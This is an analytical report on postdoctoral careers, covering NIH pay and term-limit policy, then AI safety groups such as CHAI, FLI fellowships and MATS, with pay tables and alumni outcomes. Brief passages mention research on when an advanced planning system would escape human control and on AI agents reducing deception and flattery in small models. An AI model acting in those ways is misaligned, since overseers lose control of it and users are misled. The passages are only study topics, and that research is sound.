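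The Transmitter estimates that a $70,000 minimum salary would end almost 4,000 of the 30,000 postdoc jobs on NIH funding if budgets stayed flat. Measured from the 2026 stipend, the loss would be about 2,800. Both figures assume that PIs spend a fixed sum on postdocs. On the same assumption, the 2024 raise should have cut numbers by about 7 percent, but that fall universities reported 3.7 percent more postdocs in the biological sciences and 9.3 percent more in clinical medicine. Many of these postdocs had started before the raise, had other funding or already earned more than the NIH scale. The raise may still have kept hiring lower than it would otherwise have been, but there is no sign of the large cut that the cheap labor view predicts.

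Supporters of term limits assume that postdocs stay too long, either because PIs want to keep them or because they are waiting for a post. The 2023 group wanted NIH to stop paying anyone as a postdoc after five years in total across all institutions. Earlier reports had asked for similar limits, but a National Academies review of their recommendations found that NIH had imposed limits only on particular programs, such as the three-year NRSA limit, which it can waive. NIH also shortened the period in which postdocs can apply for its K99 award, which supports the move to a faculty post, from five years to four. The 2012 group had asked for three years.

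That group had also proposed discouraging long postdocs by making experienced postdocs more expensive to employ, with raises of 4 percent in each of the second and third years and 6 percent in each of the next four. A seventh-year postdoc would then have earned 37 percent more than a new one. NIH never adopted the 6 percent raises, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. Someone with seven or more years of experience now gets 21 percent more than a new postdoc.

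Limiting how long people can be postdocs can reduce the number waiting for faculty posts without increasing the share who get one. In the invented field described earlier, 1,000 people start a postdoc each year, 200 get faculty posts and 3,200 are waiting. If everyone has the same chance of a post each year, a five-year limit would cut the number waiting to about 2,400, and 200 of each year's 1,000 would still get posts. The others would benefit somewhat from leaving sooner, given how much each extra year costs them. But the 2023 group warned that universities already move people into jobs with new titles and the same work, pay and benefits.

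Proposals to hire more staff scientists assume that much of the work needs experienced employees rather than trainees. In 2012 NIH told grant reviewers to judge a team by its qualifications and not mark down an application over job titles or salaries. The National Cancer Institute later created the R50 award for research specialists. The number of staff scientists on NIH grants still fell between 2017 and 2022. But universities reported 35,142 researchers with doctorates who were neither postdocs nor faculty in 2024, up 18.5 percent since 2020. In health fields the number rose by 35 percent, from 7,528 to 10,140, according to NCSES.

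Other funds, or NIH grants after 2022, must therefore have paid for much of that growth. Universities may also have given some former postdocs a new title, as the working group feared. The growth did not obviously come from replacing postdocs, since health fields gained 2,152 postdocs over the same four years.

A 2018 National Academies report proposed that PIs pay $1,000 for each postdoc they hire, so that they would bear some of the external costs Stephan describes. NIH does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The charge is about 1.2 percent of the $80,175 that a first-year postdoc costs, and the 2024 stipend raise was four and a half times as large. With 30,000 postdocs, the charge would raise $30 million a year, and spending that money on mentoring might do more good than the charge would do by deterring hiring.

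**Hiring new doctorates directly** assumes that some people do not need a postdoc and are only waiting for a job. Since before 2012, NIH has offered the DP5 award, which lets new PhDs run their own research right away. The 2012 group wanted to double the number of these awards, which went from 27 in 2012 to 85 in 2016 and 56 in 2023. According to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), 12 people got their first major independent grant this way in 2025, at a median age of 34, compared with 43 for those whose first was an ordinary R01. These are very strong candidates, so their success would be weak evidence of how other graduates would do, and a dozen awards cannot noticeably shorten the wait for thousands of postdocs. Companies have let far more PhDs skip the postdoc by hiring them.

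### Whether fewer postdocs has meant better placement

When fewer postdocs compete for the same number of faculty jobs, a larger share should get one. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences fell by 11 percent between 2020 and 2023. If the number of people starting postdocs fell as much and faculty hiring held steady, the 21 percent placement rate that Kahn and Ginther found would rise to a little under 24 percent.

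No data yet show whether this happened. Kahn and Ginther measured jobs ten years after the doctorate, and people who finished in 2021 will not reach that point until 2031. Studies with a shorter follow-up would still catch few of them, since biomedical postdocs often last four or five years. The data may also never be collected. Ginther and Rosenbloom report that the government suspended the 2025 round of the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, on which most of the career studies depend, and has not run its Early Career Doctorates Survey since 2017.

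The nearest available evidence is on first major NIH grants, and it is discouraging. The median age at which scientists win one was 42 in both 2021 and 2025, although NIH had raised the number of K99 awards from 437 in 2017 to 738 in 2023. The number of first-time winners fell 23 percent, from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025, which NIH attributes partly to paying grants in full. Most of these scientists finished their postdocs years ago, so the figures are weak evidence about those who trained during the shortage. But if the decline lasts, universities will be less willing to hire new professors who depend on NIH grants, which could easily cancel the advantage those postdocs get from having fewer rivals.

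## How postdoc jobs differ in academic AI safety groups

NIH funds many of the postdocs economists have studied. University AI safety groups are small, mostly in computer science, and get their funding elsewhere. Stuart Russell directs one of them, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which tries to develop provably safe and beneficial AI systems.

CHAI's *Our People* lists seven research fellows, the center's title for its postdocs. Five name Russell as their mentor, supervisor or collaborator. Of the other two, one is a political scientist who studies AI policy and the other is a postdoc at UC San Diego. Some profiles are years out of date, so a few of the seven may have left.

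Other universities host one or two such postdocs at a time, sometimes with money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. FLI lists four postdoctoral fellows since 2022, including people at CHAI, MIT and Oxford.

### Who pays

CHAI's money comes from "gifts from independent donors" who share its aims, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023). It had postdocs by 2017 but held its first government-funded workshop only in 2022. A gift to a center usually leaves more room to change direction than an R01 grant does, but the postdoc still depends on the PI to raise the next gift.

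The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awards its fellowship to a named person, as with an F32. According to its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, a fellow in the US, UK or Canada receives a stipend of $80,000 a year, 26 percent above the F32's entry level, and another $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. The fellowship lasts up to three years, according to University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. Unlike F32 applicants, FLI applicants can come from any country. According to Harvard's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, they need a mentor, typically a professor at the host university, who must promise in writing to support their research.

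FLI also requires that the research aim to reduce the risk that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Work that makes AI systems more capable in general does not qualify unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing that risk.

Fellows must also accept a condition about their next job. FLI considers it a net negative for humanity when a fellow joins a company that is racing to build AI of human level or beyond without pushing for strong, binding regulation. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and includes their safety teams. A fellow who takes such a job within two years of finishing must donate half of their gross pay every month, including stock and bonuses, to a charity that both the fellow and FLI accept. The pledge has no stated end date.

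On a salary of $350,000, the fellow would keep $175,000 before tax, more than twice the stipend. The pledge makes a company job less attractive, but fellows would still have a financial reason to take one. It probably also discourages people who already want such a job from applying. If former fellows stay in universities more often than other postdocs, that will be partly because of who applied.

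FLI took no applications in fall 2026 while it reconsidered the program, and gave no date for restarting it. A field with few donors can lose a large share of its fellowships when one donor pauses a program. NIH has also changed its funding abruptly, but biomedical postdocs have more alternative funders.

### What the alternatives pay

CHAI pays its fellows on Berkeley's salary scales. The university's union contract sets a minimum of $71,491 for new postdocs and, according to UCSF's *Pay and Benefits*, has no maximum. UC Berkeley's *Postdoctoral Employee* (2025), an advertisement for AI postdocs, allows higher offers where competition requires them. The Daily Princetonian (2025) reports that Princeton's Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, a general AI laboratory, advertised a postdoc at $100,000 with access to its computing cluster.

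Other sources cover jobs outside the postdoc. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports an employer survey's salary projection for new computer science PhDs. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) gives the pay for a job conducting and leading research at CHAI, and another UC Berkeley advertisement gives the pay for an assistant specialist there, a more junior research job. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertises AI safety work at a leading AI company.

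| Job | Yearly pay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant specialist at CHAI | $63,500–$70,700 | 12 months, extension possible |
| New postdoc at the University of California | $71,491 or more | 2 years at CHAI, renewable to 3 |
| FLI fellow | $80,000 | Up to 3 years |
| Postdoc at Princeton's AI laboratory | $100,000 | Usually 1 to 3 years |
| New computer science doctorate, average | $121,667 | |
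| Assistant research scientist at CHAI | $124,200–$156,000 | 1 year, extension possible |
| Alignment researcher at Anthropic | $350,000–$500,000, plus equity | |

A new postdoc at the University of California earns 59 percent of what an average new computer science doctorate can expect. The gap in biology was about the same in the early 2020s, when the NIH stipend was 63 percent of a typical starting salary outside academia. The projected salary for new computer science doctorates fell 9.2 percent in 2025 and another 4.2 percent in 2026, so the 2024 figure must have been close to $140,000.

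The leading AI companies are the exception. Anthropic requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, though it wants people with significant engineering experience and some familiarity with safety research. Someone who could start there at $350,000 but takes a two-year postdoc at the University of California minimum salary gives up about $554,000, not counting equity. Someone whose alternative is the average salary gives up about $98,000. Biomedical postdocs who went into industry gave up more during the postdoc, $122,000 in 2013 dollars, mainly because their postdocs lasted twice as long.

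Someone who turned down an offer from Anthropic would need strong objections to the AI companies or a much stronger taste for academic freedom than Stern's biologists, who would give up about $16,000 a year for it. New PhDs who join a safety group probably more often don't have such an offer yet.

The salaries also support part of the cheap labor view. At CHAI, a new postdoc earns 58 percent as much as the lowest-paid assistant research scientist, compared with 90 percent in biomedicine at the same university. An assistant research scientist is probably more experienced, so the two are not interchangeable. But when CHAI advertised for an assistant specialist in 2025, a new postdoc's salary was only about 9 percent higher than the specialist's, and a postdoc has a doctorate.

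### Whether a faculty job requires a postdoc

Computing Research Association (2011), whose members include university computing departments, pointed out that postdoc appointments were rising while tenure-track hiring fell, and asked whether computer science risked the same imbalance as the life sciences. NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of research doctorate recipients with definite commitments*, which gives the share of new doctorates with definite plans who were going into a postdoc, shows that computer science has not come close to that imbalance.

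| Year | Computer and information sciences | Biological and biomedical sciences |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 14.5% | 78.3% |
| 1999 | 10.8% | 77.1% |
| 2004 | 22.7% | 80.8% |
| 2009 | 25.3% | 79.0% |
| 2014 | 21.7% | 77.0% |
| 2019 | 19.7% | 67.6% |
| 2024 | 25.7% | 64.4% |

The computing share roughly doubled between 1999 and 2004, when the dot-com crash had cut technology hiring, and was high again in the 2009 recession. This suggests that some computer scientists take a postdoc when companies are hiring less.

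The latest rise fits that explanation. In computer science, 16.2 percent of 2023 doctorates who reported their plans had a definite postdoc, according to NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*. In the 2024 edition, the figure was 21.6 percent, while the share of new jobholders going to industry fell from 74.1 to 66.4 percent. The rise may already be over. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that industry's share of new computing doctorates with known jobs recovered from 54.8 percent in 2024 to 61.4 percent in 2025, while academia's fell from 40.1 to 33.1 percent.

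Many computer scientists still become professors without a postdoc. Among the 2024 doctorate recipients, 54.9 percent had a definite job, 28.0 percent of those jobs were academic, and 60.7 percent of the academic jobs were tenure-track, so about 9 percent of all the recipients went straight into a tenure-track post.

The most research-intensive universities are harder to enter straight from a doctorate. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* surveyed departments that are mostly at such universities. Of their 218 new assistant professors in 2025 whose previous position was known, 38 percent had just finished a postdoc, 34 percent came from another school and 17 percent came straight from a doctorate. Excluding those who changed schools, 57 percent came from a postdoc and about a quarter straight from a doctorate, far more than the 7.6 percent who skipped the postdoc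 in biomedicine. The association calls the postdoc "a key stepping stone", which seems right, but it is still not a requirement.

There is also less competition for faculty jobs. The departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and filled 303 of the jobs. Across all kinds of faculty jobs, the most common reason for leaving one empty was that candidates turned down the offer, which made up 46 percent of departments' answers, while a lack of suitable candidates made up 21 percent. The departments reported 3,571 professors and only 323 postdocs, or about one postdoc for every eleven professors. MIT as a whole has 1.4 postdocs for every professor.

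Competition for faculty jobs may still increase. Departments with data for every year since 2020 had 6.6 percent fewer assistant professors in 2025 than in 2024, and departments that track doctorates reported awarding 16 percent more in computer science. None of these surveys counts AI safety separately. Hiring committees may also judge safety researchers' papers differently from papers in established parts of AI.

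### Who chooses the questions

CHAI's *Work With Us* offers fellows "considerable freedom to pursue novel research projects" within the center's mission. Applicants submit a page on the research they would like to do. Fellows may lead projects with other researchers and doctoral students, advise junior researchers, and teach. Many biomedical postdocs say they lack this kind of practice. Because CHAI's description is recruiting material, it is better evidence of what the center intends than of how fellows spend their time.

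One can reasonably argue that a group like this mainly extends its PI's agenda. Donors give to CHAI because they agree with its aims, which are largely Russell's. The center defines the mission, lists the topics that interest it most and decides whether a fellow's performance justifies a third year. Each new fellow also gives the center's doctoral students skilled help at a modest salary and, if Ginther and Rosenbloom's uncertain estimate for computer science is right, may add more publications than a biomedical postdoc would.

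Fellows may also get little of the PI's time. Five fellows and a group of doctoral students share Russell as their PI, and he made hundreds of talks and media appearances in the year to April 2023 and advised several governments. At least one of the five had just finished a doctorate at CHAI. Fellows who stay at the same center are more likely to have two mentors who work on very similar topics, and Liénard and colleagues linked that similarity to a lower chance of independence.

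The fellows' own descriptions suggest otherwise. Of the five who name Russell, one studies how AI models handle unfamiliar inputs, another how agents can learn from feedback in ordinary language, and a third the conditions under which an advanced planning system would escape human control. A fourth studies abstraction in decision making, as he did for his doctorate, and the fifth gives no topic. A PI who needed labor for a single project would be unlikely to hire people with such varied research topics.

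Russell's progress report, which covers about a year, lists 13 publications with his name on them. Only two have a coauthor whom the report lists as a research fellow, while most of the rest are with doctoral students. The report also lists four papers as the fellows' own work and does not list him as an author of any of them. The fellows therefore added little to Russell's publication record that year. This is only a rough check, because three postdocs had only recently joined and a fellow can advance a PI's agenda without putting the PI's name on the paper.

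The argument for these groups depends on what newcomers would otherwise do. CHAI requires a doctorate in a technical subject and a good publication record, but no earlier work on controlling AI, so a theorist or a roboticist can spend two or three years there learning the field. Anthropic asks in its advertisement for some familiarity with safety research, which such a person may not have. Without a postdoc like CHAI's, someone with a doctorate in another part of computer science might take an ordinary industry job, with no time to study safety problems and nobody to explain which ones matter.

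Companies also offer less freedom over topics. Anthropic says its researchers work as a single team on a few large projects, and it prefers people who like collaborative work to "extensive solo efforts". Someone who wants to develop an unusual idea may do better at CHAI. Duan and colleagues found that a moderate change of topic was associated with more citations later, which suggests that a postdoc may also suit people who enter safety from a nearby field. But newcomers could get the same benefit from any mentor who gave them time, and people who already worked on safety in graduate school gain much less from an introductory postdoc.

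### When AI systems do the research work

AI systems now do much of the work that laboratories traditionally gave to junior researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic used its own models' ratings to estimate that its AI model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

AI agents now do some safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and flattering the user. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

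The agents came up with methods as well as running experiments, so the division of labor is not simply between thinking and doing. Each problem came with a measure of success, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. A postdoc does similar work when the PI has already chosen the problem and the measure.

Choosing the problem is harder to automate. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would do as well as that model about 4 percent of the time, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

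The 77 percent figure also shows that experts often disagree about which proposal is better, and their choices may turn out to be wrong. But the newer models' results suggest that skill at carrying out research doesn't automatically bring good judgment about which research to do.

PIs can increasingly get more experiments on a settled question from AI agents, which weakens the case for hiring postdocs as cheap labor. They still need people to find good questions, so the value of a postdoc is probably moving toward judgment, at least in AI research. The evidence for this comes from AI models and one company, however, and none of it measures what universities pay postdocs to do. In 2025, computing departments still expected to have 9.6 percent more postdocs within a year.

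If agents do the troubleshooting, postdocs may find it harder to learn judgment, because they will get less of the practice that defenders of the apprenticeship see in working on a PI's project. A postdoc who directs several agents on a question of their own would get more practice at planning and supervising research than most biomedical postdocs do. That takes money for computing and a PI willing to let them choose the question. FLI's $10,000 a year has to cover travel as well as computing.

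## What became of postdocs from AI safety groups

Former postdocs from an AI safety group can count as independent if they lead a research group or organization, hold funding in their own name, or publish a line of research without their former PI. The usual biomedical measure, winning an NIH R01 grant, would miss almost all of them because the agency funds little AI safety research.

Job titles make leadership fairly easy to check, but funding is harder because private donors do not always publish their grants. Publishing without the PI is the easiest condition to meet but the hardest to interpret, because someone who leaves Russell's group for a company will usually stop publishing with him, even if a manager there chooses every project. A paper without the PI is better evidence when the former postdoc clearly led the work.

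### Five people who left CHAI

CHAI lists three former postdocs or research fellows among its alumni: Karthika Mohan, Erdem Biyik and Alex Turner. At least two more have left, although CHAI still lists them as current researchers. Paria Rashidinejad was due to start as an assistant professor at the University of Southern California in fall 2024, according to USC's *Paria Rashidinejad*. Justin Svegliato announced on his homepage that he had joined Microsoft in July 2024.

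| Former postdoc | Years as a CHAI postdoc | Latest known job | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karthika Mohan | 2017–2021 | Assistant professor, Oregon State University | Yes |
| Erdem Biyik | 2022–2023 | Assistant professor, University of Southern California | Yes |
| Paria Rashidinejad | About 2022–2024 | Assistant professor, University of Southern California | Yes |
| Alex Turner | 2022–2023 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Unclear |
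| Justin Svegliato | 2021–2023 | Senior research scientist, Microsoft | Unclear |

The three professors qualify because assistant professors at US universities normally run their own groups. Turner's case is less clear. He is a core contributor to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. He may have plenty of say over his own projects, but we can't tell from a team paper.

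Svegliato was a postdoc for 21 months, then became a research scientist at CHAI and left for Microsoft 11 months later. He writes on his homepage that he is looking for a full-time research job, so the Microsoft post may not be permanent.

Another of Russell's former postdocs, Siddharth Srivastava, is now an associate professor at Arizona State University. He is not in the table because he worked in Russell's research group and CHAI lists him only as an affiliate.

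### Whether the postdoc made the difference

The three professors might have reached the same posts without CHAI. Biyik stayed for only about a year. He had already studied how robots learn from human feedback during his doctorate at Stanford, and he still does. His doctoral adviser, Dorsa Sadigh, had been a doctoral student at CHAI. Rashidinejad earned her doctorate at Berkeley and had already published with Russell.

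Mohan stayed four years, but one of her main fields is still causal inference, which she had studied at UCLA under Judea Pearl, one of the field's founders. CHAI also lists AI safety among her interests, which she may have developed during the postdoc.

All three therefore seem to have continued work they began as doctoral students. The postdoc may have given them time to publish more and apply for jobs, which fits the view that postdocs are waiting for scarce posts. It may also have improved their research in ways that a list of jobs cannot show.

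The current fellows' papers give a better idea of what a postdoc can learn. Ben Plaut wrote his Stanford dissertation on algorithms for allocating resources fairly, then worked at Lyft for two years and joined CHAI in September 2023. He lists seven papers on AI safety and marks the lead and senior authors of each. Russell is the senior author of two, both led by Plaut. Of the five without Russell, Plaut led or jointly led two and was senior author of two more.

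This looks like progress toward independence. The National Academies committee wanted postdocs to learn to publish as senior authors, and Plaut is doing so in a subject that was new to him. But both of his senior-author papers appeared at workshops, which usually accept papers more readily than the main conferences. He also relied on others at CHAI. Of his five papers without Russell, Khanh Nguyen, another fellow, coauthored four, and one of Russell's master's students coauthored three.

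Michael Cohen also publishes without Russell and would pass the publishing test, but his independence cannot be credited to the postdoc because he had his own line of research before he came to Berkeley. He and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published two papers on the safety of advanced AI agents in 2020. ML Anthology's *Cohen, Michael K* lists two conference papers from 2025, one with Russell and one without. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. Cohen was still at Berkeley when LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, compiled its profile of him.

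A paper written without the postdoc PI may still depend on an earlier supervisor. ML Anthology lists a 2024 workshop paper that Cameron Allen, another CHAI fellow, published without Russell, but the last author was Allen's doctoral adviser, George Konidaris. A stricter test would require former postdocs to publish without their doctoral advisers too.

Nguyen's case looks more like waiting for a job. His postdoc at CHAI was his second, after a year at Princeton, and in 2025 he wrote on his homepage that he was looking for a faculty or research scientist job. CHAI still listed him as a fellow in September 2026. He may have stayed by choice or found a job that CHAI has not recorded, or he may still be looking.

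### Former doctoral students

CHAI's alumni list has 15 former doctoral students, far more than former postdocs, and it omits at least three other doctoral students who have left. Scott Emmons, whom CHAI lists as an affiliate, and Erik Jenner, whom it still lists as a student, work at Google DeepMind. Russell reported in 2023 that Andrea Bajcsy had become a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

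| Latest known job | Former doctoral students | Former postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 4 | 3 |
| Head of an organization | 3 | 0 |
| Researcher at a company | 8 | 2 |
| Other job at a nonprofit | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 5 |

The table counts Rashidinejad, who was both a doctoral student and a postdoc, only as a postdoc. By this count, 39 percent of former doctoral students and 60 percent of former postdocs lead a university group or an organization. If one of the three former postdocs in these roles had taken a company job instead of a faculty post, the shares would have been almost equal.

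The former doctoral students include professors at MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Three others run organizations. Adam Gleave is chief executive and cofounder of FAR AI, a nonprofit that develops new approaches to AI safety research. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert is chief executive of Hortus AI.

CHAI's entries for the professors at MIT, Princeton and Stanford list no postdoc. Jaime Fisac worked at the self-driving car company Waymo before he joined Princeton, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell finished his doctorate in 2020 and was due to start at MIT in July 2021. Three other former students took or planned to take postdocs elsewhere and now work at Meta, FAR AI and Hortus AI. Evidently, people who had already trained in a safety group did not need a postdoc to get a faculty job.

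Companies also hire CHAI's doctoral students directly. Niklas Lauffer said in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* that he would join Google DeepMind after his doctorate to work on the safety of AI agents. He would be the fifth of the center's doctoral students to go there, after Shah, Emmons, Jenner and Michael Dennis.

These comparisons do not show that a doctorate at CHAI is better preparation than a postdoc there. Doctoral students usually spend five years or more at the center, and some left nearly a decade ago. The postdocs spent much less time there, and all but Mohan left in 2023 or 2024. CHAI also chooses postdocs partly on their publications, while doctoral applicants have usually published less. The alumni list may favor prominent people in both groups, though its omission of Bajcsy suggests that some gaps are oversights.

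### Other university groups

Comparable records are hard to find for other academic AI safety groups. Harvard's notice for the Future of Life Institute's fellowship does not include what former fellows did next. The institute's first postdocs started in 2022 and could stay up to three years, so even a complete record would cover only the first few years after their fellowships.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT is too young to have many former postdocs with settled careers. David Krueger's group at the University of Montreal has no well-known public record of what its postdocs did next.

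Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, would be a better test because it was older. Owain Evans worked there on AI safety and now runs Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit with its own research program. He lists deception in AI systems among his main interests and invites people to join his team. But CHAI, where he is an affiliate, describes his Oxford job only as full-time work on AI safety, so he may not have been a postdoc. One person's success is also weak evidence about an institute that employed many researchers, particularly since people who found organizations are the easiest to trace.

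### Shorter programs outside universities

Most people who enter AI safety research through a training program do not take a postdoc. MATS, the largest of these programs by number of alumni traced, pairs fellows with mentors at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes for 12 weeks. According to its advertisement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, each fellow gets $12,000 for computing, which is more than a Future of Life Institute postdoc gets for a year's research costs. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time of the advertisement.

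An earlier advertisement, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, reports that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security and that 10 percent cofounded a startup in the field. The 10 percent meet the test of leading an organization, though a cofounder may not choose the research. The 80 percent figure measures whether people stayed in the field, so someone who runs experiments for a manager at an AI company counts the same as someone who runs a laboratory.

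MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It broke down the results for 106 of them by their latest cohort. Weighting the cohorts by size gives the overall shares:

| Reported outcome | Share of 106 alumni |
|---|---|
| Published at least one paper after the program | 64% |
| Published at a leading conference | 33% |
| Received funding after the program | 46% |
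| Worked at an AI safety organization | 95% |
| Worked at a leading AI company | 81% |

The last two figures are doubtful. They can both be right only if MATS counts many jobs in both categories, and its own summary gives the share at safety organizations as 50 to 80 percent or more, depending on the cohort. The funding figure comes closer to measuring independence, but the money may have gone toward finishing a project with the same mentor. MATS also counted a missing answer as no funding, so the true share could be higher. The more recent cohorts have published less, as expected of people who had only just finished.

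MATS warns that its most engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on the program's effect. Admission is also selective, with about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, so alumni who do well might have done well without the program.

The survey also asked alumni how the program had helped them. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concludes that alumni credited connections and credentials more than skills, which is true only if the last three answers are added together.

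Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from a wider set of nine programs. About 80 percent of former fellows were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay calls this a rough estimate and told a commenter that he had not used a formal definition of AI safety work. The estimate provides little independent support for MATS's figure because a third of the profiles came from MATS.

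Clay also found that 11 percent of the fellows did another fellowship afterward. The share was 20 percent at ERA, another research fellowship, and 7 percent at MATS. Clay thinks the difference is because ERA takes people at an earlier stage. As with repeated postdocs, some fellows may have needed more training, and others may have been waiting for a job.

University groups have nothing this extensive. But the programs outside universities mostly measure whether people stay in AI safety, so we can't tell from their figures whether these programs produce more independent researchers than postdocs do. Many of their fellows also have no doctorate. A short program may suit someone who wants a research job at a company, but developing an unusual idea may take two or three years.

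### Why the records cannot give a rate

Of the five former CHAI postdocs whose later careers were traced, three became professors, compared with a 21 percent placement rate for recent biomedical postdocs. But with so few people, the result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

The records are probably also missing some former postdocs. CHAI had postdocs by 2017. If it has averaged three at a time, each staying two and a half years, about eight should have left between 2019 and 2026, but only five are known. If none of the other three went on to lead a group, the share of professors would fall from 60 to 38 percent. The missing people are probably less successful on average, since a center has more reason to keep track of a former postdoc who became a professor than one who left research.

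The size of the field is also uncertain. Plaut argues that published counts of AI safety researchers miss many who work in universities, partly because the counts cover organizations devoted to safety. Counting everyone who has held a safety postdoc would be even harder, since many of these postdocs work with professors whose groups aren't labeled as safety groups.

Even a complete list of former postdocs would not show what they would have done without the postdoc. The best comparison would be with people who narrowly missed a place in the same group, as in Jacob and Lefgren's study of the F32. Distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 40 percent one would take about 100 former postdocs and 100 near-miss applicants. CHAI had five known departures between 2021 and 2024, and at that pace it would need about 80 years to produce that many former postdocs, so several groups would have to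 pool their records.

The simplest improvement would be to publish where each person goes next. The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR), of which CHAI is part, already does this for doctoral students. BAIR (2026) lists what each of the year's graduates will do next, including faculty jobs and postdocs. CHAI could do the same for its fellows and update the list two and five years after they leave. UCSF traced more than 1,400 former postdocs, so a group with fewer than 20 could do it quickly.

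Lists of papers would help too, if groups marked who led each one, as Plaut does. Readers could then see how often former postdocs lead work without their old PI or doctoral adviser. Funders could report whether former fellows have won their own grants.

MATS is in the best position to run a comparison. Its mentors rank the finalists, and the program makes offers to the top applicants and puts others on a waiting list. MATS could follow the last person each mentor accepted and the first one left waiting, then ask both groups after three years what they work on and who chooses their projects. With about 100 mentors per cohort, one or two cohorts could provide a useful sample. The results would describe a 12-week program rather than a postdoc, but the Future of Life Institute and university groups could use the same method with their own shortlists.

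Postdocs might object to having their careers tracked in public. Leaving out names would not protect them, because readers could identify people in a group with only two or three postdocs at a time. An outside organization could collect the records and publish only figures pooled across groups. It would have to follow up especially carefully with people who had left research, because they have the least reason to reply.
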